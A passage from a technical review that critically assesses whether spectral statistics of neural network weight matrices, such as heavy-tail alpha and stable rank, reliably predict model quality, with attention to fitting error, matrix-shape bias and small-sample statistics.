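| NATS-Bench (images) | 0.706 | 0.653 | 0.372 | 0.116 |
| MobileNetV3 (images) | 0.812 | 0.780 | 0.535 | 0.414 |

FlexiBERT is a set of 500 small language models scored on a group of language-understanding tasks. Among pairs of similar-sized models, ranking by capacity identified the better one about 75% of the time (a tau of 0.505, ignoring ties), compared with 54% for parameter count. This is good evidence that the dimensions of a network's matrices contain information about its eventual quality that parameter count misses. Zhu and colleagues trace most of the advantage on FlexiBERT to layer type, because these designs mix attention, convolution and plain linear layers. Counting arithmetic operations recovers part of the advantage, with a tau of 0.335 for the same pairs.

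Capacity doesn't use trained weights, so none of this is evidence that they can be used to predict quality. On the GPT-2 designs, which are closest to what language-model developers compare, capacity did no better than parameter count. Javaheripi, de Rosa and colleagues (2022) created that benchmark in *LiteTransformerSearch*, training 200 designs for each of two model types and two text collections. Parameter count, excluding embeddings, had a rank correlation with final perplexity of 0.97 on one collection and 0.99 on the other. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025) note in *ZeroLM* that other methods for scoring untrained Transformers also often do worse than parameter count.

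A spectral metric that predicts quality no better than size does can still add information to size. When Zhu and colleagues removed the effect of parameter count from the GPT-2 ranks, capacity still had a partial tau of 0.329, so the two together might rank designs better than either alone. The practical gain may be small. They used capacity to choose a design for Transformer-XL, an older type of language model, and reached a test perplexity of 23.087, compared with 23.279 for the standard design. The new design had 40 million parameters and the standard one 38 million, so some of the 0.8% improvement may come from size.

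### Robustness in 116 models

Model size is also the main competing predictor in *Pretraining Shapes Spectral Structure* (Bae, Yoo and colleagues, 2026), which covers 116 published models of text, images, speech, proteins, DNA and other data. Its measure of quality is robustness, meaning how little accuracy drops when a simple classifier trained on a frozen model's outputs is tested on a different kind of data instead of familiar data. For image models, the different data is photographs with heavy noise. As with the generalization gap, a small drop does not by itself mean that a model is good.

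Bae and colleagues sort the models into 15 groups, mainly by architecture and training method, and choose a different metric for each group. The average absolute correlation with the drop in accuracy is 0.824 for the chosen metrics and 0.686 for log parameter count. The table shows nine of the groups. A positive number means a higher value goes with a larger loss of accuracy.

| Group | Models | Chosen metric | Its correlation | Log parameter count |
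|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Pythia and GPT-Neo | 16 | Average log Frobenius norm | 0.714 | 0.584 |
| BERT and similar text models | 10 | Average stable rank | 0.808 | 0.299 |
| Protein models trained like BERT | 11 | Average stable rank | −0.891 | 0.149 |
| CLIP-type image models | 6 | Marchenko-Pastur soft rank | 0.750 | −0.865 |
| Vision transformers trained on labels | 7 | Marchenko-Pastur soft rank | 0.714 | −0.950 |
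| Convolutional networks | 7 | Variation in stable rank between layers | −0.829 | −0.918 |
| Mamba | 5 | Entropy of the layers' alphas | 0.800 | 1.000 |
| Mamba-2 | 5 | Average alpha | −1.000 | 1.000 |
| RWKV, a recurrent language model | 5 | Variation in log Frobenius norm | −1.000 | 1.000 |

(Marchenko-Pastur soft rank measures roughly how much of a spectrum still looks random.)

The sign of a metric's correlation with the drop can differ between groups of models, even when they share the same basic architecture and training method. A higher stable rank went with a larger drop among the BERT-type text models but a smaller drop among the protein models. Bae and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data and to what the layers specialise in.

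In Mamba, models with a higher average alpha lost more accuracy (a correlation of +1.000, from an earlier run of the analysis), but in its successor, Mamba-2, they lost less (−1.000). Larger models lost more accuracy in both families, so alpha must have mostly risen with size in Mamba and mostly fallen with size in Mamba-2. Alpha therefore adds no information beyond size in either family.

The comparison with parameter count is less favourable than the averages suggest, because of how Bae and colleagues chose the metrics. For the "leave-one-out" correlations in the table, they drop one model at a time, calculate the correlation among the others, and report the median, but they never predict the model they left out. They also picked each group's metric and sign using the measured drops of all its models, so the selection happened outside the cross-validation. They acknowledge in an appendix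 that their p-values don't correct for this selection.

Trying several metrics on a small group of models can easily produce a strong correlation by chance. With five models, a metric unrelated to robustness will reach a rank correlation of at least 0.9, in either direction, about 8% of the time. Someone who tries ten such metrics, all independent of one another, has a 58% chance of finding at least one that does. Real metrics overlap, so the true risk is somewhat lower. The best single metric for all 116 models had an average correlation of only 0.245. Choosing one metric for each of eight architectures raised the average to 0.745, and choosing one for each of 15 groups raised it to 0.824. Some of that rise may be genuine, but chance probably explains part of it, because smaller groups make chance fits easier to find.

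The correlation leaves out DistilBERT, two small protein models and a DNA model because they broke the pattern, and removing exceptions makes a correlation stronger. DistilBERT's exclusion is also puzzling, because the stated reason is that it has a lower stable rank than BERT and a smaller drop, which fits the pattern reported for that group.

Log parameter count had no such help, since it is a single quantity, but it still matched or beat the chosen metric in six of the 15 groups. Bae and colleagues credit the spectral metrics with 13 groups because they treat log parameter count as wrong when its sign differs from the direction they expected. But for the spectral metrics, they took the expected direction from the results. With one metric used for every group, average stable rank reached 0.724, only slightly above the 0.686 for parameter count, and average alpha reached 0.448. In five groups,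 the chosen metric was the Frobenius norm or its variation between layers, neither of which requires singular values.

The team also made predictions for new families before testing them, which is much better evidence than a correlation in the original groups. They count three out of three as correct. Two of these tests compared only two models each, and in both the larger model was more robust, so they can't separate the metric from size. For one of the pairs, the protein models AMPLIFY-120M and AMPLIFY-350M, the team correctly predicted which was more robust but greatly overestimated the larger model's drop. They predicted about 0.53, and the actual drop was 0.132, the smallest in the group.

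The third test is the strongest. Across 11 models of brain recordings, the chosen metric had a correlation of 0.822 with the drop, with the predicted sign. Those 11 exclude LUNA-base, whose result contradicted the prediction. Bae and colleagues suggest that LUNA-base didn't fit the pattern because it trained on much more data.

### Checkpoints from one training run

Researchers with few trained models often use many checkpoints from each run. This produces dozens of data points at little extra cost, but, as with the translation models, most of the resulting correlation may come from a shared trend over time. Here is an invented run with five checkpoints:

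| Checkpoint | Loss | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.60 | 4.55 |
| 2 | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| 3 | 4.40 | 3.80 |
| 4 | 3.95 | 3.30 |
| 5 | 3.60 | 3.05 |

The rank correlation between alpha and loss is 1 and the ordinary correlation is 0.985, but both quantities fall roughly in a straight line during training. If a straight line is subtracted from each, the correlation between what remains is exactly zero. When alpha was unusually low for that point in training, loss was no more likely to be low than high. The step number would have predicted loss as well as alpha did.

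*Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, guards against this in several ways. It calculates a correlation within each run and then averages over runs, so that a run with many checkpoints counts once. It also removes the trend over time from both series before correlating them, using linear, quadratic and logarithmic fits in turn. All 90 runs had a positive correlation, which it counted as 90 observations regardless of the number of checkpoints.

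Removing the trend doesn't make checkpoints independent, because neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested a score for how strongly a small disturbance to a model would grow during later training. After controlling for the learning rate and the size of the weight updates, the score had a partial correlation of 0.692 with the growth, but with only ten checkpoints and two controls, the p-value was 0.057. The true p-value is probably higher, since the calculation assumes independent observations and the checkpoints shared a training history. The learning rate and the size of the updates were better predictors of how far apart the disturbed and undisturbed updates ended up, with correlations of 0.984 and 0.979, compared with 0.640 for the score.

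The sign of a correlation can also change within one training run. *Spectral Edge Dynamics of Training Trajectories* (2026) follows a ratio between two singular values that describe the path of training, and correlates it with validation loss over short windows. The correlation was about −0.95 late in pretraining, about +0.83 after a change in the training data, and about −0.75 once the model began to overfit. Each window covered only seven measurements, so these correlations may largely reflect two smooth curves moving in the same or opposite directions. Still, a user who calibrated the ratio in one phase would have misjudged the direction of validation loss in the next.

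Checkpoints from a training run are better evidence when held-out loss starts to rise and the metric reverses direction too. If loss only falls during the run, a steady correlation gives little evidence of how the metric would rank two different finished models.

### The argument from measured loss

Loss on new text is a harder baseline for a spectral metric to beat than model size. Anyone with the weights can run the model on recently published text and measure its loss on each token. If these losses are roughly independent and have a standard deviation of 3, a million tokens give the average loss with a standard error of 0.003. For a user who wants to know held-out loss, a spectral metric only gives a less accurate estimate of something that is easy to measure.

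Wilson and colleagues argue for data-free metrics partly because training sets are huge and often secret, but held-out loss doesn't need the training set either. They also mention that models from leading laboratories are hard to compare, but spectral metrics can't help with models whose weights are secret too.

Even when loss has been measured, a spectral metric could still add information about another kind of quality. Testing this requires controlling for loss. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) does so when it compares how well different descriptions of a checkpoint, including stable rank and other singular value statistics, predict differences in test loss 500 training steps later. Its baseline consists of the weight norm, training loss and current test loss. Without current test loss in the baseline, a metric that merely tracked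 it would appear to add information about future loss.

A spectral metric could add the most in predicting performance after fine-tuning, which pretraining loss predicts poorly. But in the models Kulkarni and colleagues studied, effective rank predicted it no more reliably than loss did, and it was worse than loss at predicting performance on unfamiliar text.

The most common practical argument for spectral metrics is that benchmarks can be contaminated. A model that saw the test questions during training can score well without being able to answer similar new ones, and outsiders often can't check for this. A spectral metric doesn't use a test set, so there are no answers to leak. Measuring loss on text published after a model's release also avoids contamination, but a model tuned for conversation may predict ordinary web pages worse than the version it came from and still be more useful.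 New test questions would address this problem better than a spectral metric, unless someone has shown that the metric predicts usefulness among conversational models. Developers could also manipulate some spectral metrics by rescaling the weights.

A better argument for spectral metrics is that they could help locate faults. Loss is one number for a whole model, whereas every layer has its own spectrum. Bae and colleagues tested this by repairing four layers at a time, choosing layers flagged by a spectral metric, random layers, or the layers the metric ranked least suspicious. The table shows the change in accuracy drop for four models, where negative numbers are improvements.

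| Model | Flagged layers | Random layers | Least suspicious layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base (text) | −0.224 | −0.163 | −0.150 |
| GPT-2-large (text) | −0.348 | −0.098 | −0.046 |
| ESM2-35M (proteins) | −0.133 | 0.003 | −0.048 |
| CBraMod (brain recordings) | −0.038 | −0.033 | 0.026 |

Repairing the flagged layers worked best in all four models and beat repairing random layers in nine of ten text models. The advantage was large for GPT-2-large, but in BERT-base repairing random layers gave almost three quarters of the benefit. The metric that flags layers sometimes differs from the one that ranks whole models. A smaller drop doesn't always mean a better model, because a repair can also reduce accuracy on familiar data. In a separate experiment that removed the weaker directions from text models' outputs, the drop shrank by 24%, but the models kept only 87.5% of their accuracy on familiar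 data. Bae and colleagues say they haven't yet separated the two effects.

Using a spectral metric to find a bad layer doesn't require it to rank models correctly, so most of the objections to ranking don't apply. Loftus's mislabelled data is a similar case, where alpha was useful for a question about the training data but not for choosing training settings. A developer with test data could also look for a bad layer by altering each one and measuring the loss again, but in a network with hundreds of matrices, spectra might show where to start.

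Spectral metrics may save little computing time over measuring loss. Zhu and colleagues computed the singular values of LLaMA-7B's matrices, including several pruned versions of each, in about six minutes on one GPU. Running a model of that size takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations for a million tokens. A GPU that sustains 50 trillion operations per second would finish in under five minutes. Spectra save much more work when the alternative is a large labelled dataset or human ratings. Scores that use only a model's design can also avoid the need to train it, and Zhu and colleagues scored all 500 FlexiBERT designs in two milliseconds.

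The remaining case is a quality that nobody can measure yet, such as how a model will cope with a kind of data that doesn't exist when it is released. A reliable spectral metric would be valuable here, because loss on today's text can't settle the question. Bae and colleagues designed their metric for this situation. But the sign of its correlation with robustness differs between groups of models, so their procedure for an unfamiliar type of model starts by measuring the robustness of at least four similar ones. With only four models, a metric unrelated to robustness would still rank them perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in twelve.

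## Whether the tail of a spectrum can be measured reliably

Supporters and critics of spectral metrics also disagree about measurement. Alpha is an estimate, though the comparisons so far treat each reported value as a fixed property of a matrix. The estimate depends on which eigenvalues the analyst fits, how many there are, and whether they follow a power law. An error that hardly matters when distinguishing a trained layer from a random one can be larger than the difference in alpha between two good models.

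### Fitting the tail

WeightWatcher fits alpha with a procedure that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) describe in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*. Few histograms follow a power law from end to end, so the analyst chooses a cut-off, x_min, and discards the eigenvalues below it. For the n eigenvalues that remain, the maximum-likelihood estimate of alpha is the exponent that makes them most probable:

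α = 1 + n / Σ ln(λᵢ/x_min)

Statisticians call this the Hill estimator. If the cut-off is 1 and the five eigenvalues above it are 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, their logarithms add up to 4.17, so alpha is 1 + 5/4.17, or 2.20. Some authors, including Mason-Williams and colleagues, write the formula without the 1. That version gives the exponent for the share of eigenvalues above a given size, which is always one lower than the exponent of the density. An alpha of 3 in one paper can therefore describe the same tail as an alpha of 2 in another.

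The software chooses the cut-off with the smallest Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the same measure as the fit distance in the translation study. This distance is the largest gap between the share of tail eigenvalues below a given value and the share the fitted curve predicts. If 70% of the tail eigenvalues lie below 3 and the curve predicts 62%, the gap at 3 is 0.08. A cut-off that is too low biases alpha by including eigenvalues that don't follow the power law, while one that is too high discards good data.

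Clauset and colleagues suggest that about 50 tail values are enough to estimate alpha reliably, but only if the cut-off is right. In their simulations, estimating the cut-off accurately took about 1,000 tail values, although they deliberately made the test difficult. Each matrix in the smallest GPT-2 model has at most 768 eigenvalues, including those below the cut-off.

Later theoretical work has found weaknesses in the procedure. When the data follow a power law exactly, the best choice is to keep every value, but *On a minimum distance procedure for threshold selection in tail analysis* (2018) shows that the share of values the procedure keeps stays random, however large the sample. According to the review *Choosing the threshold in extreme value analysis* (2026), the procedure tends to set the cut-off too high and has a larger average squared error than an ordinary Hill estimate.

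Fitting a fixed share of the eigenvalues removes the random choice of cut-off, but alpha still depends on the share. Loftus varied the share from 30% to 5% for a typical trained network and got alphas from 1.47 to 1.87. He calls this moderate stability and points out that alpha still ordered his noise levels consistently. That defense is fair when every network has the same shape and the analyst uses the same share throughout, but it doesn't help a reader compare alphas from two papers with different cut-offs.

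### The size of the error

The standard error of alpha is approximately (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of tail eigenvalues. For an alpha of 3 and 50 tail eigenvalues, it is 2/√50, or about 0.28, so the true value could easily be anywhere from 2.4 to 3.6. The table shows how the error shrinks as n grows. The last column gives the difference in alpha between two layers that would equal two standard errors.

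| Tail eigenvalues | Standard error at alpha 3 | Difference needed between two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.63 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.28 | 0.8 |
| 200 | 0.14 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

The formula holds for independent values and a known cut-off. Eigenvalues repel one another, which probably makes the real scatter smaller than the formula predicts, but searching for the cut-off makes it larger. Mason-Williams and colleagues trained 100 small networks on digits, which allows a direct check. Their standard errors imply that the alpha of a given hidden layer varied by about 0.25 to 0.39 from one network to the next, close to what the formula predicts for tails of 50 to 200 eigenvalues.

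An error of 0.28 is small compared with the range from 2 to 6 that Martin and Hinrichs favor, so a single fit can distinguish a layer at 2.5 from one at 5, but not a layer at 3.0 from one at 3.2.

Averaging over layers reduces the error. If 49 matrices each have an independent error of 0.28, their average has an error of 0.04. But the differences between whole models are small too. In the 2021 survey, the average alphas of the three larger GPT-2 models were all within 0.16 of one another. Mason-Williams and colleagues measured average alphas of 3.87 for GPT-2 and 4.01 for GPT-2 Large, with standard errors of 0.14 and 0.09 based on the spread between layers. The difference is smaller than its standard error of 0.16, although the spread includes real variation between layers, so the fitting error alone is smaller. Even if the difference is real, it is the opposite of what the models' quality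 would predict. GPT-2 Large has the higher alpha, which should indicate a worse model, but its perplexity on Wikipedia text is 19.4, compared with 29.9 for GPT-2.

### Why a straight line does not show a power law

If a tail follows a power law, the share of eigenvalues above x is (x/x_min)^(1−α), which plots as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Papers often show such a plot as evidence of a power law, but other distributions can look straight too. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, a log-normal (whose logarithm follows a bell curve) and an exponential, the standard example of a tail that is not heavy. All three samples looked roughly straight on this kind of plot.

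Fitting a line to the histogram also gives inaccurate estimates of alpha. For 10,000 values drawn from a power law with an alpha of 2.5, the fitted line gave 1.39 with bins of equal width and 1.19 with bins of increasing width. Maximum likelihood gave 2.50.

A proper test simulates many data sets from the fitted power law and refits each one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if 10% or fewer of the simulated sets lie further from their own fits than the real data do from the original fit. With 100 values, this test typically couldn't reject the power law for any of the three samples, so Clauset and colleagues recommend a likelihood-ratio test as a second step. It compares how probable the data are under two fitted distributions and checks whether the difference could be due to chance.

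Mason-Williams and colleagues ran this test on every layer of several pretrained models. Each cell below gives the number of layers where the power law fitted significantly better, the number where the alternative did, and the number where the test was inconclusive.

| Model | Against an exponential | Against a log-normal | Against a truncated power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7, 3, 39 | 0, 3, 46 | 0, 7, 42 |
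| GPT-2 Large | 14, 0, 131 | 0, 0, 145 | 0, 18, 127 |
| Pythia-1B | 5, 0, 59 | 0, 0, 64 | 0, 2, 62 |

The zeros in the last column mean little, because a truncated power law includes the ordinary one as a special case and always fits at least as well. The first column is a bigger problem for the heavy-tail view, because the test couldn't distinguish a power law from an exponential in about 80 to 90% of the layers. These results show only that one matrix has too few large eigenvalues to settle the question, not that the tails are light.

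Mason-Williams and colleagues got a clearer answer by pooling the eigenvalues of their 100 small networks, which gave 51,200 for each hidden layer. The tails were heavier than exponential, since a power law fit them better than an exponential did. But a log-normal, a truncated power law and a stretched exponential all fit better than the power law.

*Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) reached a similar result another way. In a true power-law tail, the Hill estimate should hardly change as the cut-off moves, but in most of the trained matrices the paper examined, the estimate never stabilized. Hodgkinson and colleagues, who belong to the heavy-tail school, accept part of this criticism. They acknowledge that many other densities have tails that data can't distinguish from power laws.

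Alpha can still be a useful summary of how steeply a tail falls, even if the tail is not a power law. But the steepness then changes along the tail, so alpha has no single correct value, and moving the cut-off can reverse the ranking of two models by alpha.

### Truncated power laws

A truncated power law models the changing steepness directly. Its density is proportional to x^(−β) · e^(−λx), where λ is a decay rate here, not an eigenvalue. On a log-log plot, its slope at x is −(β + λx). With β = 2 and λ = 0.1, the curve falls like a power law with an exponent of 2.1 at x = 1, 3 at x = 10, and 5 at x = 30. An ordinary power-law fit to such a spectrum could return very different alphas depending on the cut-off.

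Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three spectra from their translation models. One had a straight stretch on the log-log plot, and the ordinary fit found it. The other two had none, which they say typically happens when the fitted alpha is above 4. For those two, the truncated curve fitted more closely than the ordinary one and covered more of the spectrum. The wider coverage makes the closer fit more convincing, because fitting a smaller part of a spectrum tends to shrink the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance.

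The truncated fit adds a second parameter, the decay rate λ. Searching for the best cut-off, β and λ together takes a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues put the cut-off at the peak of the histogram, which they found was also more stable. They suspect that this choice explains why β did badly when they varied the width of their models. The decay rate did better, but it changes with the scale of the weights. The truncated fit therefore describes the spectrum better but doesn't give a single scale-free number for ranking models.

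### Matrix shape and aspect-ratio bias

The shape of a matrix affects alpha even before training. For a random matrix with variance 1, the Marchenko-Pastur edges are 0 and 4 if the matrix is square, and 0.25 and 2.25 if it has four times as many rows as columns. Fitting the Hill estimator to the largest half of each spectrum gives an alpha of about 2.1 for the square matrix and 3.5 for the taller one. The cut-off also affects alpha in untrained matrices. Loftus used only the largest tenth of the spectrum and got 6.5 for an untrained 784 by 512 layer.

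In *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias*, Hu, Goel and colleagues (2025) call this effect aspect-ratio bias. They measured untrained image classifiers, whose layers should all look equally untrained, and found that the usual method gave some layers much higher alphas than others. Widening the networks also raised the alpha of the last layer.

Their remedy, FARMS, slides a window of the same shape, usually square, over every layer's weight matrix to cut out overlapping submatrices. For each layer, it computes the eigenvalues of each submatrix, merges them into one list, and fits alpha to that list. On the untrained networks, this made the alphas nearly equal across layers and widths.

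Hu and colleagues tested FARMS mainly by using its corrected alphas to adjust individual layers. When they removed 80% of LLaMA-7B's weights with AlphaPruning and SparseGPT, the perplexity was 96.0 with ordinary alphas and 79.4 with FARMS. That was the best result from 16 combinations of window size and number of windows. The average was about 86.8, and two combinations were worse than the ordinary method. The four runs with the largest window, 4,096 by 4,096, are the fairest test because that window leaves square matrices whole and divides only the rectangular ones. All four improved on the ordinary method, with perplexities from 82.6 to 89.6. With 70% of the weights removed, the gain was within the noise (18.5 compared with 18.7).

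The results for training were more modest. TempBalance, which sets learning rates by alpha, normally skips the first and last layers and others with few eigenvalues. Including them lowered the accuracy of VGG19 on CIFAR-100 from 74.19% to 73.22%. Using FARMS with every layer included raised it to 74.28%. The main benefit is that developers no longer have to choose which layers to skip.

Only one small experiment comes close to ranking models. Hu and colleagues trained two-layer networks of different widths to imitate a known target and measured how well the weights aligned with it. Alignment had a correlation of −0.89 with FARMS's alpha and −0.51 with the ordinary alpha. The stronger correlation supports the correction, but the experiment measured alignment, not held-out loss, and they did not use FARMS to rank finished models of different architectures.

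Smaller windows also make weak signals harder to detect. As Hu and colleagues argue, a signal along one direction spreads over the whole matrix, so every window contains some of it, but each contains only a fraction. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with noise of variance 1, a signal needs a strength above 64 to produce an eigenvalue outside the bulk. If the signal is spread evenly, it needs a total strength above about 92 to do so in a 2,000 by 2,000 window.

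### Comparing architectures

Two versions of one design usually have matrices of the same shapes, so aspect-ratio bias largely cancels when we compare them. Two architectures often differ in the shape, number and role of their matrices. For example, language models commonly let several attention heads share keys and values to save memory. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, this can shrink the key and value matrices from 4,096 by 4,096 to 4,096 by 1,024. By the calculation above, the change in shape raises their alphas from about 2.1 to 3.5 before training starts.

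For convolutional layers, the analyst must also choose how to reshape the weights. A layer with 3 by 3 filters, 64 inputs and 128 outputs can become one 128 by 576 matrix or nine 128 by 64 matrices. In an untrained layer, the largest eigenvalue is about 8 times the smallest for the single matrix and 34 times for each of the nine. With nine matrices, the analyst can fit one alpha to all the eigenvalues together or average nine alphas. Hu and colleagues compared these two options within FARMS, and the accuracy of their trained networks differed by less than 0.2 points. The choice could affect reported alphas more than this small difference suggests, because TempBalance uses only the layers' relative alphas.

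The tail is hard to measure in output layers, which can have too few eigenvalues or be much longer than they are wide. A classifier with ten classes has only ten eigenvalues in its last layer. Among the 100 networks of Mason-Williams and colleagues, the average alpha of that layer was 3.8, which looks healthy, but its standard error of 0.8 implies a standard deviation of about 8 across networks. In a language model, the unembedding matrix has many eigenvalues, but its shape is the problem. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 dimensions and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a random matrix of that shape and variance 1 would have all its eigenvalues between 0.77 and 1.26. Changing the vocabulary size would change this range, and therefore alpha, even in an untrained model.

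A model's spectra also depend on how its weights are stored. GPT-2 keeps the query, key and value weights of each attention layer in one matrix three times as wide as it is tall, whereas many other models keep them in three square matrices. Splitting GPT-2's matrices wouldn't change the model's predictions, but it would change the spectra and raise the number of matrices in the smallest model from 49 to 73. The three parts can also have different tails. In *Early-stopping for Transformer model training*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fitted them separately in small English-to-Chinese translation models and found the most pronounced and stable heavy tail in the first layer's value matrix. A single fit to the combined matrix would have obscured this difference. The paper tested the power law only against an exponential, so the tail may follow some other heavy-tailed curve.

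Averaging over layers combines all these effects. A plain average counts every matrix equally, whatever its size. If a block has four matrices with an alpha of 3 and a new design adds a small fifth one with an alpha of 6, the average rises to 3.6, although the original four are unchanged. Weighting the matrices by size would give a different average. Comparing only matrices with the same role is safer, but some have no counterpart in other architectures; Mamba, for instance, has no attention matrices.

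Architectures also start from different random weights. Mason-Williams and colleagues gave copies of one small network different starting spectra and found that a higher alpha before training tended to mean a higher alpha afterwards. Some points seemed to break this pattern, but many of the alphas for those points were fitted to fewer than 50 eigenvalues. When the researchers refitted the hidden layers using at least 50 eigenvalues, the pattern became much clearer. A difference in alpha between two designs can therefore come partly from how their developers initialised the weights.

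## What small studies can show and how to validate a spectral metric

More accurate estimates of alpha would not settle whether it predicts quality, because many studies also compare too few models. Others include many runs but count repeated runs of one design as separate evidence. These problems affect studies by both critics and supporters of spectral metrics.

### How many models a correlation needs

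With six models, a rank correlation (rho) must reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Of the 720 possible orders of six models, only 24 (3.3%) give a correlation of at least 0.886 in either direction, while 42 (5.8%) give at least 0.829. The free energy scores of Wilson and colleagues had correlations of 0.66 on six Pythia models and 0.77 on six Qwen3.5 models, ignoring the sign. Random orders give correlations at least that strong 17.5% and 10.3% of the time.

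Counting only orders whose correlation has the predicted sign halves these figures to the 9% and 5% given earlier. This is reasonable for the free energy, because its theory fixes the sign in advance, but not for a metric whose sign the researchers took from their results. Even then, the uncertainty is large. For Pythia, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.96 to 0.33, so the true correlation could be nearly perfect, absent or mildly in the wrong direction.

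A study also needs enough models to detect a relation that exists. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, meaning that the study would find a significant result 80% of the time if the relation were real. For a true correlation r, the number of models needed is roughly

n = 3 + (2.80 / artanh r)²

where 2.80 combines the cut-offs of the normal distribution for 5% significance (1.96) and 80% power (0.84).

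| True correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.7 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.1 | 783 |

If the true correlation is 0.5, a study of six models will find a significant result less than one time in six. Any significant correlation it does find will be at least 0.89, far above the true value. A literature of small studies that reported only significant results would therefore look impressive even if the metrics were mediocre.

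Small studies can also miss real relations. Within a single model size, Kulkarni and colleagues would detect a partial correlation of 0.3 only about one time in six, so the lack of a significant result at most sizes is weak evidence against effective rank. With all 108 models pooled, they would detect a correlation that strong most of the time, so the weak result there is stronger evidence.

### Which runs count as separate models

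These figures assume independent models. Suppose a researcher trains six designs with five random seeds each, where runs of the same design differ only in their starting weights and the order of the data. If differences between designs account for 95% of the variation in both the metric and the loss, the 30 runs carry about as much information as 30/(1 + 4 × 0.95²), or 6.5, independent models. Someone who treated the runs as 30 independent models would accept a rho of 0.37 as significant.

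Near-duplicate networks also make trained predictors look better than they are. In *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, Thomas Unterthiner and colleagues examined an earlier collection of image classifiers with three seeds per combination of settings. The variance of the generalization gap was about 10⁻⁵ between seeds, compared with 10⁻³ across all the networks. A predictor trained on a network from one seed can therefore do well on a test network from another seed just by recognising the settings. To avoid this, Unterthiner and colleagues trained only one network per combination.

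Running several seeds is still useful for measuring noise, as long as the researcher averages their results first. Loftus did this in his label-noise experiment and reported 21 data points, not 63. He had started with six noise levels, and he considers the R² values from fits to those six levels inflated.

Checkpoints from one run are even less independent. A study that trains a predictor on checkpoints should keep all those from the same run together, in either the training set or the test set. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) follows this rule for nine collections of image classifiers.

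The number of independent observations also depends on the claim. Six Pythia models count as six observations for a claim about Pythia, but as closer to one for a claim about language models in general, because they share their training text and recipe. Showing that a metric works across families requires many families, and few published studies of language models include more than three or four.

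### Predictors trained on thousands of networks

Unterthiner and colleagues studied 120,000 networks, which seems to avoid the problem of small samples. Each network had only 4,970 weights. For each of four image datasets, the researchers drew about 30,000 random combinations of seven settings, including the optimizer, the learning rate and the share of the training data used. They described the weights and the biases of each layer by their mean, variance and five percentiles, which gave 56 numbers per network. Decision trees fitted to half of the networks predicted the accuracy of the other half with an R² between 0.984 and 0.993.

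Much of this success did not require looking at the weights, since the seven training settings alone gave an R² between 0.918 and 0.935. Eight plain norms, one each for the weights and biases of the four layers, did even better, with an R² of 0.960 to 0.983. The networks also varied widely in quality, which made prediction easier, because it is easier to tell a working network from a failed one than to choose between two good ones. On greyscale CIFAR-10, the best network reached 56% accuracy, and the largest group was near 10%, which is chance.

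The predictors still worked in new settings, but less well. When they were fitted to networks for one dataset and applied to networks for another, Kendall's tau was between 0.60 and 0.80, compared with 0.85 to 0.93 on the same dataset. The researchers also fitted a predictor to the last-layer statistics of the small networks and used it to rank much larger ResNets of three widths. Its tau with test accuracy was 0.28, 0.59 and 0.32, compared with 0.83, 0.77 and 0.64 for ranking by training accuracy.

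Researchers have since built a field around such predictors, which *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes as treating trained weights as a kind of data. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) retested the layer-statistics approach on larger image classifiers and compared it with predictors that represent a network as a graph and process every weight. In the last row of the table, the test networks had designs the predictor had not seen.

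| Networks | Parameters | Tau, statistics | R², statistics | Best tau | Best R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers, handwritten digits | about 20,000 | 0.879 | 0.989 | 0.919 | 0.998 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | about 11 million | 0.837 | 0.890 | 0.902 | 0.953 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | about 21 million | 0.877 | 0.811 | 0.940 | 0.979 |
| Vision transformers of varying design | 2 to 48 million | 0.795 | 0.554 | 0.863 | 0.962 |

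Simple statistics still rank the larger networks fairly well, but they predict accuracy poorly on unseen designs. The graph-based predictors do much better, which is good evidence that weights contain information about quality even when the architecture changes. However, the unseen designs were in the same size range as the training designs, so the result doesn't show that a predictor works on models larger than those it was trained on.

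These predictors also need many networks with known accuracy. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues had 8,000 ResNet18 checkpoints, and when they used only a tenth of the training set, the R² of the statistics-based predictor fell from 0.890 to 0.684. Nobody has thousands of large language models to train a predictor on. The graph-based predictors are also hard to scale, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues list models with billions of parameters as a remaining limitation.

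Running the network may be more reliable than using only its weights when architectures differ. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) compares predictors that use only the weights with predictors that use a network's responses to chosen inputs. On a set of image classifiers with varying architectures, the predictors that ran the network did significantly better.

None of this directly supports alpha or effective rank. The success of trained predictors shows that the weights contain information about model quality, but not that any fixed formula extracts that information.

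### What small models can and cannot establish

Small models are best for finding out how something works, because a researcher can train them many times and change one thing at a time. For example, Prakash and Martin's experiments on removing correlation traps would have been hard to run on a 120-billion-parameter model.

A small model can also refute a general claim. Mason-Williams and colleagues found untrained layers with an alpha between 2 and 6, which shows that an alpha in that range does not guarantee that a layer has been trained, and larger experiments can't change that. But failures among small digit classifiers don't refute a narrower claim, such as one stated in advance that alpha ranks only large, well-tuned models of one family.

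Small models can also show how a single training setting affects a spectrum, as Kulkarni and colleagues' experiments with batch size did. The direction of such an effect may well carry over to larger models, but its magnitude may not.

What small models can't establish is that a ranking survives scaling up. Take two invented architectures whose loss falls with size at different rates:

| Parameters | Loss of A | Loss of B |
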